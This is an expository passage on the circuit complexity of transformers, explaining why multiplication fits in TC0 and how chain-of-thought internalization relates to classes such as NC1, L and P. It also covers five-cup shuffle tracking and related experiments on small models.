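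Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions go beyond TC0 because they fetch an instruction by its exact position and find the most recent change to a cell. Kraus and colleagues identify these kinds of retrieval, along with copying long strings, as the operations that fail to generalize to longer inputs.

If a chain of thought generalizes to inputs of every length in this idealized sense, its task is in TC0, so by the converse theorem some fixed-depth transformer could do the task without the chain. It follows that if no fixed-depth transformer can do a task without a chain, any chain used for it will fail on long enough inputs.

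For a task outside TC0, the theorem only rules out generalization to arbitrarily greater lengths. A model might still handle inputs twice as long as those in training and fail only on much longer ones. The idealized learner also picks the simplest model, from a restricted set, that fits every training example perfectly, but gradient descent is not guaranteed to do so.

Kraus and colleagues also got around their own limit by letting the vocabulary grow. They give every position in the input a unique token, called a signpost, so the chain of thought can name a cell directly instead of relying on its position in the text. Each entry in the chain also records the cell's old value alongside the new one. If the entries for cell 17 are "0 to 1", "1 to 0" and "0 to 1", then the cell has become 1 twice and stopped being 1 once, so it must now hold 1. The model can therefore work out a cell's current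 value by counting entries, without finding the most recent one. With both changes, the idealized learner can simulate any Turing machine on inputs of any length, and the chain grows only in proportion to the machine's running time.

Real models have limited vocabularies, but their contexts are also limited, so N/2 signposts are enough for a model that takes at most N tokens.

Kraus and colleagues trained 6-layer transformers on chains of up to 30 or 50 symbols and tested them on inputs up to twice as long. On parity, models that wrote ordinary steps failed on the longer inputs, while models that recorded changes worked up to double the length. When tracking five objects through rearrangements, models using signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved this further. The scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the paper reports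 the best three random seeds for each format, chosen using validation data that included the longer lengths.

They also tried the formats on three existing language models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, without further training. Signposts in the prompt generally improved the models' written reasoning, especially on longer problems. In another test, the models read code that repeatedly reassigned variables and had to state the final values without writing any steps. All three did much better when each line had a comment showing the old and new values, such as "1 -> 0", so the layout of the question also affects what a model can work out without written steps.

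## Why does multiplication fit into a fixed number of layers?

Multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes 81 single-digit products, none of which depends on another. The written solution also contains eight long additions in a row, but we can add the partial products in any order, so the additions don't have to form a chain. The carry does seem unavoidable, because it moves through a sum one column at a time and can travel its whole length. For example, 333,333 × 3 is 999,999, but 333,334 × 3 is 1,000,002, so raising the units digit by one changes every digit of the answer.

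### 99 × 99 without carrying

To multiply 99 by 99, first sort the digit products by column. The units column gets 9 × 9 = 81, the tens column gets two such products, which make 162, and the hundreds column gets 81. Call these column sums c₀, c₁ and c₂. The school method then works from right to left:

- Units: 81. Write 1, carry 8.
- Tens: 162 + 8 = 170. Write 0, carry 17.
- Hundreds: 81 + 17 = 98. Write 8, carry 9.
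- Thousands: 9. Write 9.

The answer is 9801. Each line needs the carry from the line above, so the serial depth of this method grows with the number of digits.

A formula gives the same digits without passing anything along. Let S_k be the sum of c_j · 10^j over all columns j from 0 to k. Then

digit k = ⌊S_k / 10^k⌋ mod 10.

| Column k | S_k | ⌊S_k / 10^k⌋ | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 81 | 1 |
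| 1 | 81 + 1,620 = 1,701 | 170 | 0 |
| 2 | 81 + 1,620 + 8,100 = 9,801 | 98 | 8 |
| 3 | 9,801 | 9 | 9 |

S_k leaves out the columns to the left of column k because they add only multiples of 10^(k+1), which can't change digit k. The values 81, 170, 98 and 9 are the column totals, carries included, from the school method. I will write t_k for this total, ⌊S_k / 10^k⌋. Each row of the table uses only the column sums, so we can compute all the rows at once.

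### Adding long numbers in blocks

The formula removes the chain of carries but requires very large numbers. For two nine-digit factors, S₈ can be as large as 80,000,000,001, and the last S_k is the whole product, which has up to 18 digits. An activation, one of the numbers a model passes from layer to layer, often has 16 bits, so it can take at most 65,536 values. The TC0 theorems allow activations with on the order of log n bits, but S_k can have on the order of n digits. A circuit or model therefore has to spread S_k over many places without bringing back the chain of carries.

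Threshold circuits can add many numbers in a fixed number of layers by cutting them into short blocks. To add 100 long numbers, we cut each into two-digit blocks and add up the blocks in each position separately. Each total is at most 100 × 99 = 9,900, so it has at most four digits and carries only into the next block to the left. Suppose the numbers have three blocks each, with totals of 4,312, 6,507 and 8,790 from right to left. The lower two digits of each total stay in place and form the number 900,712. The upper two digits move one block to the left and form 87,654,300. Adding these two numbers gives 88,555,012, the sum of all 100.

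The circuit finds each block total the way threshold gates count 1s. It weights the digits by their place and uses one gate for every possible total from 1 to 9,900. For n numbers, blocks of about log₁₀ n digits keep the totals below roughly n², so the circuit stays polynomial in size.

Only two long numbers are left to add, but a carry could still run from one end to the other. A carry enters a column exactly when some column further right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to 9. In 2,996 + 1,004, the units add up to 10 and the tens and hundreds each add up to 9, so a carry reaches the thousands and the answer is 4,000. AND and OR gates can check this condition for every possible starting column at the same time.

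The whole circuit multiplies all pairs of digits, adds up the blocks, and adds the two remaining numbers in a fixed depth. Lecture notes by Kayal and Hegde (2015), in *Topics in Complexity Theory*, give another proof, which computes the carries into all columns of the long sum in parallel. Their adding circuit has depth 5 and about n³ gates, and Kayal and Hegde note that smaller ones exist.

### Three levels of gates are enough

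Siu and Bruck multiplied two n-bit numbers with threshold circuits of depth 4, and others later cut such circuits to about n² gates. In *Optimal Depth Neural Networks for Multiplication and Related Problems*, Siu and Roychowdhury reduced the depth to 3, which is the minimum.

Their argument uses binary numbers, but it can also be followed in decimal. Digit 8 of a nine-digit product is 5 if S₈ lies between 500,000,000 and 599,999,999, or between 1,500,000,000 and 1,599,999,999, and so on. Since S₈ never exceeds 80,000,000,001, there are only 80 such intervals. Two threshold gates can test each interval, because a gate with large enough weights can compare S₈ with a fixed number without first computing the digits of S₈. The first level of gates multiplies the digits (in binary, an AND gate multiplies each pair), the second makes the comparisons, and the third combines the results.

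The weights in these comparisons grow exponentially with the number of digits. Siu and Roychowdhury use a theorem by Goldmann, Håstad and Razborov to replace the gates with ones whose weights grow only polynomially, without adding a level.

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses two transformer layers for each level of gates, so a circuit of depth 3 would take six layers, and GPT-2 Small has twelve. This doesn't prove that GPT-2 Small can multiply nine-digit numbers, because the construction has a token for every gate and wire, while a nine-digit problem has only 19 input tokens. Many gates would have to share each position.

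### Why simpler circuits fail

Multiplication needs threshold gates because it can be used to count. For example, 1011 × 1111 is 1,123,221. The middle digit, 3, is the number of 1s in 1011, because the middle column adds up the four digits of 1011, each multiplied by 1. In binary, carries would spoil the count, so we put about log n zeros between neighboring bits to absorb them. The last bit of the count is the parity, so a multiplication circuit can compute parity once we add these zeros to its input.

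Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in *Parity, Circuits, and the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy* (1984) that fixed-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can't compute parity, and concluded that they can't multiply either. Multiplication is therefore outside AC0, though it is in TC0. Combined with Li and colleagues' result on constant precision, this means a fixed-depth transformer can't multiply arbitrarily long factors in one pass if its numbers don't gain bits as the input grows. Adding two numbers is easier, since AC0 circuits can do it.

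Two levels of threshold gates aren't enough for multiplication either. *Threshold Circuits of Bounded Depth* (Hajnal et al., 1993) studied circuits that read two strings of bits and report whether the number of positions where both have a 1 is odd. If a small depth-2 circuit with polynomially bounded weights could do this, the output of at least one first-level gate would have to differ noticeably between odd and even cases. But each gate's output depends on each string only through a weighted total with few possible values, and among strings with the same totals the odd and even cases almost cancel, so the circuit needs exponentially many gates. Multiplication does too, because putting zeros between the bits again makes one column of the product add up to the number of shared 1s.

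### Long products and division

Multiplying many numbers together is also in TC0, although it looks more serial than multiplying two. The usual way to compute 12 × 17 × 4 is to find 204 first and then multiply it by 4 to get 816. For 1,000 numbers, this takes 999 multiplications in a row. Kayal and Hegde explain how to do it in TC0 by replacing the long product with many small ones.

The product of 12, 17 and 4 can be found from their remainders after division by several small primes. Divided by 7, the three numbers leave remainders of 5, 3 and 4. These multiply to 60, which leaves 4 when divided by 7, so the full product must also leave 4. The same calculation gives a remainder of 2 for the prime 11 and 10 for the prime 13. The product is 816, the only whole number below 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001 with the remainders 4, 2 and 10.

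With 1,000 factors, each small product would still take a long chain of multiplications, so the method turns it into a sum. Every nonzero remainder modulo 7 can be written as a power of 3. For example, 5 ≡ 3⁵, 3 ≡ 3¹ and 4 ≡ 3⁴ (81 leaves a remainder of 4). To multiply these remainders, the method adds their exponents, 5 + 1 + 4 = 10. Powers of 3 repeat every six steps modulo 7, so 3¹⁰ leaves the same remainder as 3⁴, which is 4. A circuit of fixed depth can look up the exponents in a small table and add them, for all the primes at once.

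To recover the answer from the remainders, the circuit computes 4 × 715 + 2 × 364 + 10 × 924 = 12,828 and takes the remainder after division by 1,001, which is 816. The constants 715, 364 and 924 depend only on the primes, so they can be built into the circuit. Siu and Roychowdhury reduce the depth to 4 for a product of n numbers and to 3 for division.

For a long time, writing out the known circuit for each input length, for division or for products of many numbers, took more computation than theorists wanted to allow. Hesse, Allender and Barrington solved this problem in 2002 with circuits that a very simple program can describe. Their 2014 *Corrigendum to “Uniform constant-depth threshold circuits for division and iterated multiplication”* withdrew part of a corollary, but the main theorem about division still stands.

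### Digits already written

Deng and colleagues' model writes its answer one digit per pass, starting with the units digit. Each pass can therefore use the digits already written, which contain information about the carry.

Suppose the model is computing 999,999,999 × 999,999,999 and has written the eight lowest digits, the last of which is a 0 in column 7. To get digit 8, it needs t₇, the sum of column 7 plus the carry into it. Column 7 sums to 648. Column 6 sums to 567, so it alone carries 56 into column 7. The columns further right can raise this carry by at most 8, so t₇ is between 704 and 712. Because the digit in column 7 is 0, t₇ must be 710, and the carry into column 8 is 71. Column 8 sums to 729, adding the carry gives 800, and the model writes 0.

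By the same reasoning, the previous digit of the answer and three column sums determine the next digit, for every column and every pair of factors with up to nine digits. Longer factors need more column sums, but the number grows only with the logarithm of the length. A model trained on reversed digits could therefore need much less computation per pass than the formula for S_k suggests. This wouldn't work if the model wrote the leading digit first, because that digit can depend on a carry from the far right.

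### What a trained model does

Multiplication circuits show what weights could compute, but training might produce weights that compute something else. To see what training produced, Bai and colleagues compared two of their two-layer models for four-digit multiplication, the one that had internalized the written steps and the one that had failed after direct training.

They first randomly changed one digit of a question and measured how much the model's scores for each answer digit changed, using 1,000 samples for each pair of positions. In the internalized model, the answer digits responded to the question digits that should affect them. In the directly trained model, the middle answer digits did not respond properly to the earlier question digits.

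To test whether the models had computed the column totals t_k, the researchers fitted a linear probe, which predicts t_k from a weighted sum of activations. They took the activations from the second layer, after attention but before the MLP. The predictions for columns 2 to 6 were much more accurate for the internalized model. This shows that its activations contain information about the totals, but a probe can't establish that the model uses it.

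The attention patterns suggest how the model assembles the totals. The digits of the two factors are a₀ to a₃ and b₀ to b₃, units first. In the first layer, each head at a given position attends to one or two digits, typically one from each factor, and stores that information at the position. In the second layer, the heads that help predict an answer digit attend to a few of these positions.

To get the hundreds digit of the answer, for example, the model needs the products a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, and the carry from the tens and units columns. The first layer collects the pair (a₂, b₀) at the position of b₀, and the pairs (a₁, b₁) and (a₀, b₂) at the position of b₂. It collects the pairs for the tens column, (a₁, b₀) and (a₀, b₁), at the position of the answer's units digit. Second-layer heads read from all these positions. The researchers aren't sure where the model gets a₀b₀, but that product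 has little effect on the hundreds digit.

The storage sites help explain how two layers can be enough. The last position doesn't have to fetch every pair of digits, because earlier positions already fetched some of them while the model was processing the question and writing the earlier digits. This also fits Deng and colleagues' guess about why deleting steps from the left works better.

The remaining step is a sum over columns. Dividing S_k by 10^k gives c_k + c_{k−1}/10 + c_{k−2}/100 and so on, a weighted sum in which more distant columns count less. Attention computes weighted sums, so the internalized model's method looks more like the formula for S_k than like the school method with its chain of carries. This is an interpretation of the attention patterns, though. Bai and colleagues describe their work as a partial reverse-engineering and don't explain step by step how the model rounds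 the sum and extracts the digit.

They argue that digit k requires all the products a_i b_j with i + j ≤ k, and that direct training fails because the model never learns these long-range dependencies. The requirement holds if the model has only the question to work from, but a model that can read its earlier answer digits can use the alternative described above, which needs only nearby columns. We can't tell from the experiment that changed digits of the question whether the model uses this alternative.

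Another objection, from *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026), is that the dependencies seem long-range only because transformers receive the digits on a single line. In a two-dimensional grid of digit products, each step of long multiplication involves only neighboring cells, and a 321-parameter model that repeats a local rule is enough to multiply. But the rule moves information only a fixed distance per repetition, so carrying across a long number takes many repetitions. This method saves parameters but not serial steps, so it doesn't help explain why a fixed number of layers is enough.

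### How the model represents digits

A first-layer head that attends to two digits outputs a weighted average of two vectors, one for each digit. The possible outputs therefore form ten clusters of ten points, one cluster for each value of the first digit, and the cluster centers are arranged in the same shape as the points within each cluster. Such a set of sums is called a Minkowski sum. The output identifies both digits, so a later nonlinear step, presumably the MLP, can compute their product.

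The internalized model represents digits with a regular geometry. Six functions describe its representation of a digit n fairly well: a constant, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), cos(2πn/5), sin(2πn/5) and (−1)ⁿ. The last separates even digits from odd ones. The pair with 2πn/5 arranges the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on another, with n and n + 5 at matching corners, so the ten digits are the corners of a pentagonal prism. Circles suit this task because last-digit arithmetic wraps around after 9, as a clock does after 12. The directly trained model's final layer showed no obvious pattern of this kind.

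Bai and colleagues measured the fit by R², the share of the variation that the six functions account for. The median was 0.84 for the vectors that represent the input tokens, 0.95 for the weights of the last MLP and 0.99 for the final layer's activations. Since each fit uses six functions for only ten values, random numbers would give an R² of about 0.56 on average. The result is therefore convincing for the final layer but weaker for the input vectors. Including the remaining frequencies makes the fit perfect, as it must be with as many functions as values.

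### Training with column totals

Direct training got stuck in the same way each time. The model quickly learned the two lowest digits and the leading digit, and later learned the hundreds digit, but it never learned the four digits between the hundreds digit and the leading digit. A 12-layer model showed a similar pattern.

If the missing ingredient was the column totals, then teaching the model to compute them should help. Bai and colleagues attached a linear readout to each of two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to predict t_k at every position of the answer. For 99 × 99, the targets would be 81, 170, 98 and 9. With H = 2 heads and eight answer digits, the additional loss is

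L_aux = (1/H) Σ_h (1/8) Σ_k (z_k^h − t_k)²,

where z_k^h is the readout from head h at digit k. The total loss is the usual language-modeling loss plus λ times L_aux.

With this auxiliary loss, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy without training on any written steps. It also learned the middle digits, with column 5 last. Its method was similar to the internalized model's. The first layer gathered pairs of digits in much the same way, but one head in the second layer attended to all the relevant digits at once.

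This isn't quite direct training, because the targets t_k are intermediate results that someone has to compute with the multiplication algorithm. They give the model part of what the written steps would have provided, as a training signal instead of text. The researchers acknowledge that the fix is specific to multiplication, but it shows that the directly trained model failed for lack of guidance, since the same two layers could represent a solution.

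### Did internalizing multiplication test the limit?

One theoretical result seems to conflict with the success of stepwise internalization. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that a hard-attention transformer needs a chain of thought whose length is at least proportional to N to compute the middle bit of the product of two N-bit numbers. They conclude that fine-tuning models to reason in fewer and fewer steps will probably run into architectural limits.

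Amiri and colleagues prove their bound for transformers with hard attention. If the chain of thought is much shorter than the input, fixing some of the input bits is enough to fix the transformer's answer, whatever the remaining bits are. The middle bit of a product can still change when those bits are fixed. But the paper leaves open whether the bound holds for other models of attention, and real transformers can average over many positions, which is how they count. The bound also describes only how the required chain length grows with N, so it doesn't give the length needed for nine-digit factors.

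Their experiments agree with those of Bai and colleagues. Small transformers trained directly on binary numbers of up to 16 digits failed to generalize, and in a separate test with 12-digit numbers, accuracy was lowest for the middle digits. The models succeeded at all lengths when they used a chain of thought based on the Fourier transform, which takes about N log N steps instead of the N² of the school method. Amiri and colleagues treat multiplication as a task in TC0 that is hard to learn without written steps.

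The TC0 limit rules out one-pass solutions only for tasks outside TC0, and multiplication is in TC0 at every length. The 99% accuracy of Deng and colleagues' nine-digit model is therefore not evidence against the limit, and the limit can't explain why their method failed on eleven digits.

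## Which reasoning tasks should resist internalization?

If a task is outside TC0, no fixed-depth transformer can do it in one pass on inputs of every length, so training shouldn't be able to remove all of its written steps. But no one has proved that any task in P is outside TC0. Theorists instead show that certain tasks are at least as hard as every other task in some complexity class.

A reduction translates every instance of one task into an instance of another, and AC0 circuits must be able to compute the translation. A task is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every task in the class reduces to it. If fixed-depth threshold circuits could solve one NC1-complete task, they could solve every task in NC1 by first translating the input into an instance of the complete task.

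Two more classes, L and NL, lie between NC1 and P. L contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with about log n bits of memory, enough to hold a few positions in the input. In NL, the algorithm may also guess, and the answer is yes if some series of guesses succeeds. The table lists the classes from easiest to hardest, and each contains the ones before it.

| Task | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
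| State of a lamp with an "on" button and an "off" button | AC0 | Only the last press matters |
| Multiplying or dividing two long numbers | TC0 | The column sums and carries don't have to wait for each other |
| Parity, counting modulo n | TC0, not AC0 | Count, then look up the remainder |
| Tracking three shuffled objects | TC0, not AC0 | Two counts, one after the other, give the answer |
| Tracking five shuffled objects | complete for NC1 | Shuffles can imitate AND and NOT gates |
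| Evaluating nested logical formulas | complete for NC1 | Any circuit of logarithmic depth can be written out as a formula |
| Following a chain of pointers | complete for L | The current position is all the memory needed, but it can take n values |
| Finding out whether a route exists in a network of one-way links | complete for NL | An algorithm can guess the route link by link |
| Evaluating a general circuit | complete for P | Circuits can imitate any polynomial-time algorithm |
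| Planning in a Markov decision process | complete for P | Choices imitate OR gates and chance imitates AND gates |

### Computing AND with five cups

In 1986, David Barrington proved that shuffling five cups can simulate any circuit of logarithmic depth.

Let shuffle A move whatever is under cup 1 to cup 2, and likewise 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Let shuffle B move 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. Given two bits x and y, follow these instructions:

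1. If x = 1, do A.
2. If y = 1, do B.
3. If x = 1, undo A.
4. If y = 1, undo B.

If x is 0, only B and its reversal happen, and everything ends up where it started. Everything also ends up where it started if y is 0. If both bits are 1, a ball under cup 1 goes to cup 2, back to cup 1, then to cup 5 and finally to cup 3. Tracing the other cups in the same way shows that the four instructions together move 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1. So a ball that starts under cup 1 ends under cup 3 if x AND y is true, and under cup 1 otherwise, which means that tracking the ball is enough to compute AND.

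The four instructions act like one conditional shuffle, which we can use inside a longer list. This shuffle cycles the cups in a different order than A does, so we rename cups 3, 2, 5 and 4 as 2, 3, 4 and 5. The renamed instructions do A exactly when x AND y is true. We then replace line 1 with these instructions and line 3 with their reversal, and let a third bit z control B. The resulting ten instructions compute (x AND y) AND z.

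NOT is easier. Undoing A if x = 1, then doing A regardless of x, has the effect of doing A exactly when x is 0. AND and NOT together give OR.

Unconditional shuffles can merge with a neighboring instruction, so each level of gates makes the list at most four times as long. A circuit of depth 10, which can combine 1,024 bits, becomes a list of at most 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 instructions. For depth c · log₂ n, the length is at most n^(2c), which is polynomial in n.

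By Barrington's theorem, as Li and colleagues state it, AC0 circuits can translate every problem in NC1 into a list of shuffles of five objects. The circuits can write out this list because each shuffle depends on at most one input bit. Tracking five shuffled cups is therefore at least as hard as any problem in NC1. It is also in NC1 itself, because neighboring shuffles can be merged in pairs, so it is complete for NC1.

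### Three cups and five cups

With three cups, the same method can compute x AND y but not (x AND y) AND (z AND w). Let A swap cups 1 and 2, and let B swap cups 2 and 3. For x AND y, doing A and B and then undoing A and B produces a rotation that moves 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. In the longer formula, both halves produce rotations. The order of two rotations of three cups doesn't matter, so doing both and then undoing both leaves the cups where they started, whatever the bits are.

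A collection of reversible moves is a group if it includes the result of doing any two moves in a row and the reversal of every move. All the moves that come from "do A, do B, undo A, undo B", along with their combinations, form a group within the first, and the same step can be repeated using only those moves. If repeating it eventually leaves only "do nothing", the original group is solvable and cannot keep producing AND gates this way.

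- A counter gets there in one round, because adding 2 and then 5 is the same as adding 5 and then 2.
- Three cups have 6 rearrangements, which shrink to 3 and then 1.
- Four cups have 24, which shrink to 12, then 4, then 1.
- Five cups have 120, which shrink to 60 and then stay at 60.

The 60 remaining rearrangements of five cups are those that take an even number of swaps. They form a group called A5.

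The word problem of a group is to compute the product of a sequence of its elements. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) collects the known results that this problem is in TC0 for every solvable group and complete for NC1 for every non-solvable one.

For three cups, a parallel method needs only two counts. Let R be the rotation that moves 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Each rearrangement is some number of Rs, possibly followed by a swap of cups 1 and 2. For example, swapping 2 and 3 is one R and then the swap of 1 and 2, and swapping 1 and 3 is two Rs and then the same swap. Rotating after a swap has the same effect as rotating the other way before it, so we can move all the swaps to the end if we reverse each rotation once for every swap that came before it.

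Suppose the instructions swap cups 2 and 3, then 1 and 2, then 1 and 3, then 2 and 3 again. They contain 1, 0, 2 and 1 rotations, with 0, 1, 2 and 3 swaps before them. Rotations that follow an odd number of swaps are subtracted, so the total is 1 − 0 + 2 − 1 = 2 rotations, and the four swaps cancel out. Two rotations take a ball from cup 1 to cup 3, and following the instructions one at a time gives the same answer.

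The first count finds, at every position, whether the number of earlier swaps is odd or even, and the second adds up the signed rotations modulo 3. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) combines two simple automata in a similar way, using a two-layer state-space model. This is an alternative to the transformer that reads its input recurrently. With suitable weights, the model can track three objects through any number of moves, but in experiments, training often failed to find solutions that worked on longer sequences.

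"State tracking" therefore covers tasks of different difficulty. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) links it to practical skills such as following characters in a story, analyzing chess moves and running code. But running code can mean increasing a counter, which is easy to do in parallel, or repeatedly swapping the values of five variables, which is as hard as any task in NC1. Results about internalizing one of these tasks, like those of Tsilivis and colleagues discussed below, may not apply to another.

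### Brackets and equations

A long sum is in TC0 because the order of addition doesn't matter, but brackets impose an order. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies two tasks, evaluating expressions that mix addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with brackets, and solving systems of linear equations. Both use arithmetic modulo a prime, so that each number is a single token. The paper proves that, if TC0 differs from NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width and logarithmic precision can do either task in one pass at every length.

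Arithmetic with brackets can express Boolean logic. If true is 1 and false is 0, then NOT x is 1 − x and x AND y is x × y. Evaluating nested arithmetic is therefore at least as hard as evaluating nested Boolean formulas, which is complete for NC1.

Tracking a ball under five shuffled cups can be written as a system of linear equations. Each cup has one unknown at each moment, equal to 1 if the ball is there and 0 otherwise. If the eighth instruction swaps cups 1 and 4, the unknown for cup 1 after eight steps equals the unknown for cup 4 after seven. For n swaps, this gives 5(n + 1) equations in as many unknowns, and the solution shows where the ball ends up. The theorem only shows that solving linear equations is at least as hard as NC1, so it may be harder.

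According to Feng and colleagues, a transformer of fixed size can evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve systems of equations if it writes out the steps. Five layers are enough to simplify an expression one operation at a time, copying the rest, and four are enough to eliminate variables from the equations one by one.

They then trained models with 3 to 5 layers and a width of 256 on a million examples per dataset. The expressions had 4 to 6 operators and the systems of equations had 3 to 5 variables. They added two other problems: finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list, and edit distance, the lowest cost of turning one string into another. Three-layer models that wrote their steps were nearly perfect on all four tasks, even though the steps for five equations took about 500 tokens. Models trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60%. Adding layers usually helped these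 models, but their accuracy dropped sharply as the problems got longer.

These experiments are a weak test of Feng and colleagues' theory, though the team regards the results as confirming it. The theorems concern expressions of unlimited length, so they don't imply that a five-layer model will fail on six operators. Direct training also fails on multiplication, which is in TC0, so its failure on a task doesn't show that the task is outside TC0. None of the impossibility theorems covers the longest increasing subsequence or edit distance. Both can be solved by finding the best path through a table of intermediate results, which is no harder than NL if the weights are small, but these experiments don't show whether they are easier still.

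Feng and colleagues' third impossibility result is about context-free languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules that can nest, like brackets within brackets. Again assuming that TC0 differs from NC1, there is at least one such language for which no fixed-depth transformer can test membership in one pass at every input length. If the grammar is also part of the input, the test is P-complete.

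### Pointers, circuits and plans

If each page of a book contains only the number of the page to turn to next, the obvious way to find where a reader ends up after 1,000 page turns is to turn the pages. A list of shuffles of five cups translates easily into such a book, with one page for each cup at each step. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) uses a translation of this kind, from five-object shuffles to path reachability, which is complete for L.

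Following page numbers is harder than tracking the ball because the reader can be on any of n pages, while the ball is under one of only five cups. We can still save steps by replacing the number on each page with the number on the page it points to. After ten rounds of this, each number points 1,024 page turns ahead. But each lookup has to choose among n pages, which requires a depth of about log n with two-input gates. So the whole method has depth (log n)² rather than log n.

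If each page can list several page numbers, the task is to find whether any route leads from one page to another. This is graph reachability, which can represent chains of inference such as "A implies B, B implies C". Merrill and Sabharwal note in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that, under standard conjectures, a fixed-depth transformer can't decide whether two nodes in a graph are connected, but one whose number of layers grows with log n can.

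Circuit evaluation is the hardest case in the table because an AND gate can depend on two long computations that share parts in arbitrary ways. The problem is complete for P, so a fixed-depth method for it would give fixed-depth methods for everything in P.

Planning is equally hard in general. In a Markov decision process, a planner chooses an action in each state, chance determines the next state, and some states give a reward. Such a process can imitate a circuit if each gate becomes a state. The planner chooses which input to visit next at an OR gate, while a coin flip decides at an AND gate. Reaching an input that is 1 gives a reward. If all NOT gates are at the inputs, which we can always arrange, the planner can guarantee a reward exactly when the circuit outputs 1.

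Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 paper by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis as evidence that planning is difficult. They suggest that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass, though this may not hold for short plans.

### Shallow transformers with and without written steps

Li and colleagues tested both tasks that should resist internalization and tasks that should not. They trained transformers with a width of 512 and 8 attention heads, varying the number of layers. Each run lasted up to a million steps and used 64 new problems per step, so the models couldn't memorize the answers.

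The experiments compared three kinds of training. In the first, the model learned from the final answer alone. In the second, called "hint", it still answered in one pass but was also trained to predict the running result at each position of the input. In the third, it wrote the running results as tokens. Hints are a useful control because written steps give a model both more information to learn from and more forward passes. If information were all that mattered, hints should help about as much as written steps.

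| Task | In one pass | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers modulo 2 or 7 | Shallow models with hints do well at moderate lengths | Better, especially on long inputs |
| Composing shuffles of five objects | About 20% most of the time, the same as guessing | Solved |
| Squaring a number repeatedly modulo a prime | Much worse than with written steps | Solved, even with one layer |
| Evaluating a circuit | Much worse than with written steps | Solved |

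The models with written steps succeeded once they had more than a few layers. Their test was also stricter, because a solution counted as correct only if the model predicted every token of the chain. On the three tasks the researchers considered hard to parallelize, written steps always beat hints, and the gap was largest for the shallowest models. So the failure on five objects wasn't just due to a lack of intermediate answers to learn from.

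The repeated-squaring result is weaker evidence. The task is computing r^(2^n) modulo p, where n is the number of squarings. Cryptographers conjecture that this can't be done much faster than by squaring n times, even with many processors. The conjecture applies only if p meets certain conditions, such as being the product of two large primes. In the experiment, p was a prime below 1,000, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their setup doesn't fully meet the conditions.

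With such small numbers, the results quickly start to repeat. Squaring 3 repeatedly modulo 7 gives 2, 4, 2, 4 and so on, so the result after 1,000 squarings is 4 because 1,000 is even. The same approach works for every p and r in the experiment, since the result can be looked up in a fixed table once the squarings are counted. The task as tested is therefore in TC0, though the table would be large. The models that failed at it may have been too small to store the table or may not have learned this method.

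### Can a model succeed on most inputs?

A model could still internalize, in the loose sense, a task outside TC0 if only a few inputs are hard. This isn't possible for the five-cup task if TC0 differs from NC1, because any list of shuffles can be disguised as a random one.

After each shuffle in the list, we insert a random shuffle and then its reversal, which doesn't change the result. We then merge each original shuffle with the reversal before it and the random shuffle after it, so every shuffle in the new list is completely random. To hide the final result too, we add another random shuffle at the end and undo it once we have the answer.

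If a circuit tracked 95% of random lists correctly, we could use it on any list by disguising the list in many different ways, running the circuit on each version, and taking the most common answer. These steps fit into a fixed depth, so a method that works on 95% of random lists at every length would put the problem of tracking five cups in TC0.

He and colleagues cite a stronger result by Miles and Viola for A5. On random lists of moves from this group, fixed-depth circuits can do essentially no better than guessing, which is right 1 time in 60. For threshold circuits, this must also depend on TC0 differing from NC1, since otherwise they could track five cups perfectly. When all 120 rearrangements are allowed, a model can do slightly better than guessing, because it can count the instructions that take an odd number of swaps and so rule out half of the possible results.

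To test the prediction, He and colleagues trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 group elements. Models that wrote the running result after each element solved lists of every length. Models without a chain did well on short lists, but their accuracy fell to the predicted level as the lists grew. The accuracy of larger open-weight reasoning models, given the same problem in words, also dropped to the baseline when the researchers removed their chains.

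Removing the chain from a model trained to use one is a poor way to measure how serial a task is, because in these experiments it reduced accuracy to chance on every group, from the least serial to the most. A model that always had its running results in the text may never have learned to answer without them. He and colleagues also report that models trained to write a fixed number of steps succeeded only when they wrote one step per element. But merging two moves of A5 takes a table of only 3,600 entries, so a chain half as long should be possible in principle, and its failure seems to be a limit of training.

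### What is proved and what is conjectured?

AC0 is provably smaller than TC0, since parity is in TC0 but not in AC0. Counting modulo any number greater than 1 and tracking three or five shuffled objects are also outside AC0. No one has proved that any two of the classes TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P differ, so threshold circuits of fixed depth might even solve every problem in P.

With constant precision, a transformer can compute only functions in AC0, so it provably cannot track five cups at every length. But the same theorem rules out parity, which one-layer transformers learned in Li and colleagues' experiments. They explain that their sequences were too short for the limit to show, and that 16-bit numbers behave like logarithmic precision at such lengths. The unconditional result is therefore a poor guide to which tasks will resist internalization in practice. The division between three cups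 and five is more useful, but it depends on a conjecture.

For tasks near the bottom of the table, resistance to internalization depends on weaker assumptions. Five cups resists only if TC0 is smaller than NC1. Circuit evaluation and planning resist if TC0 is smaller than P, which could be true even if TC0 and NC1 are equal. Tasks that are complete for the same class either all resist internalization or can all be internalized, so a fixed-depth method for five cups would also give one for nested formulas.

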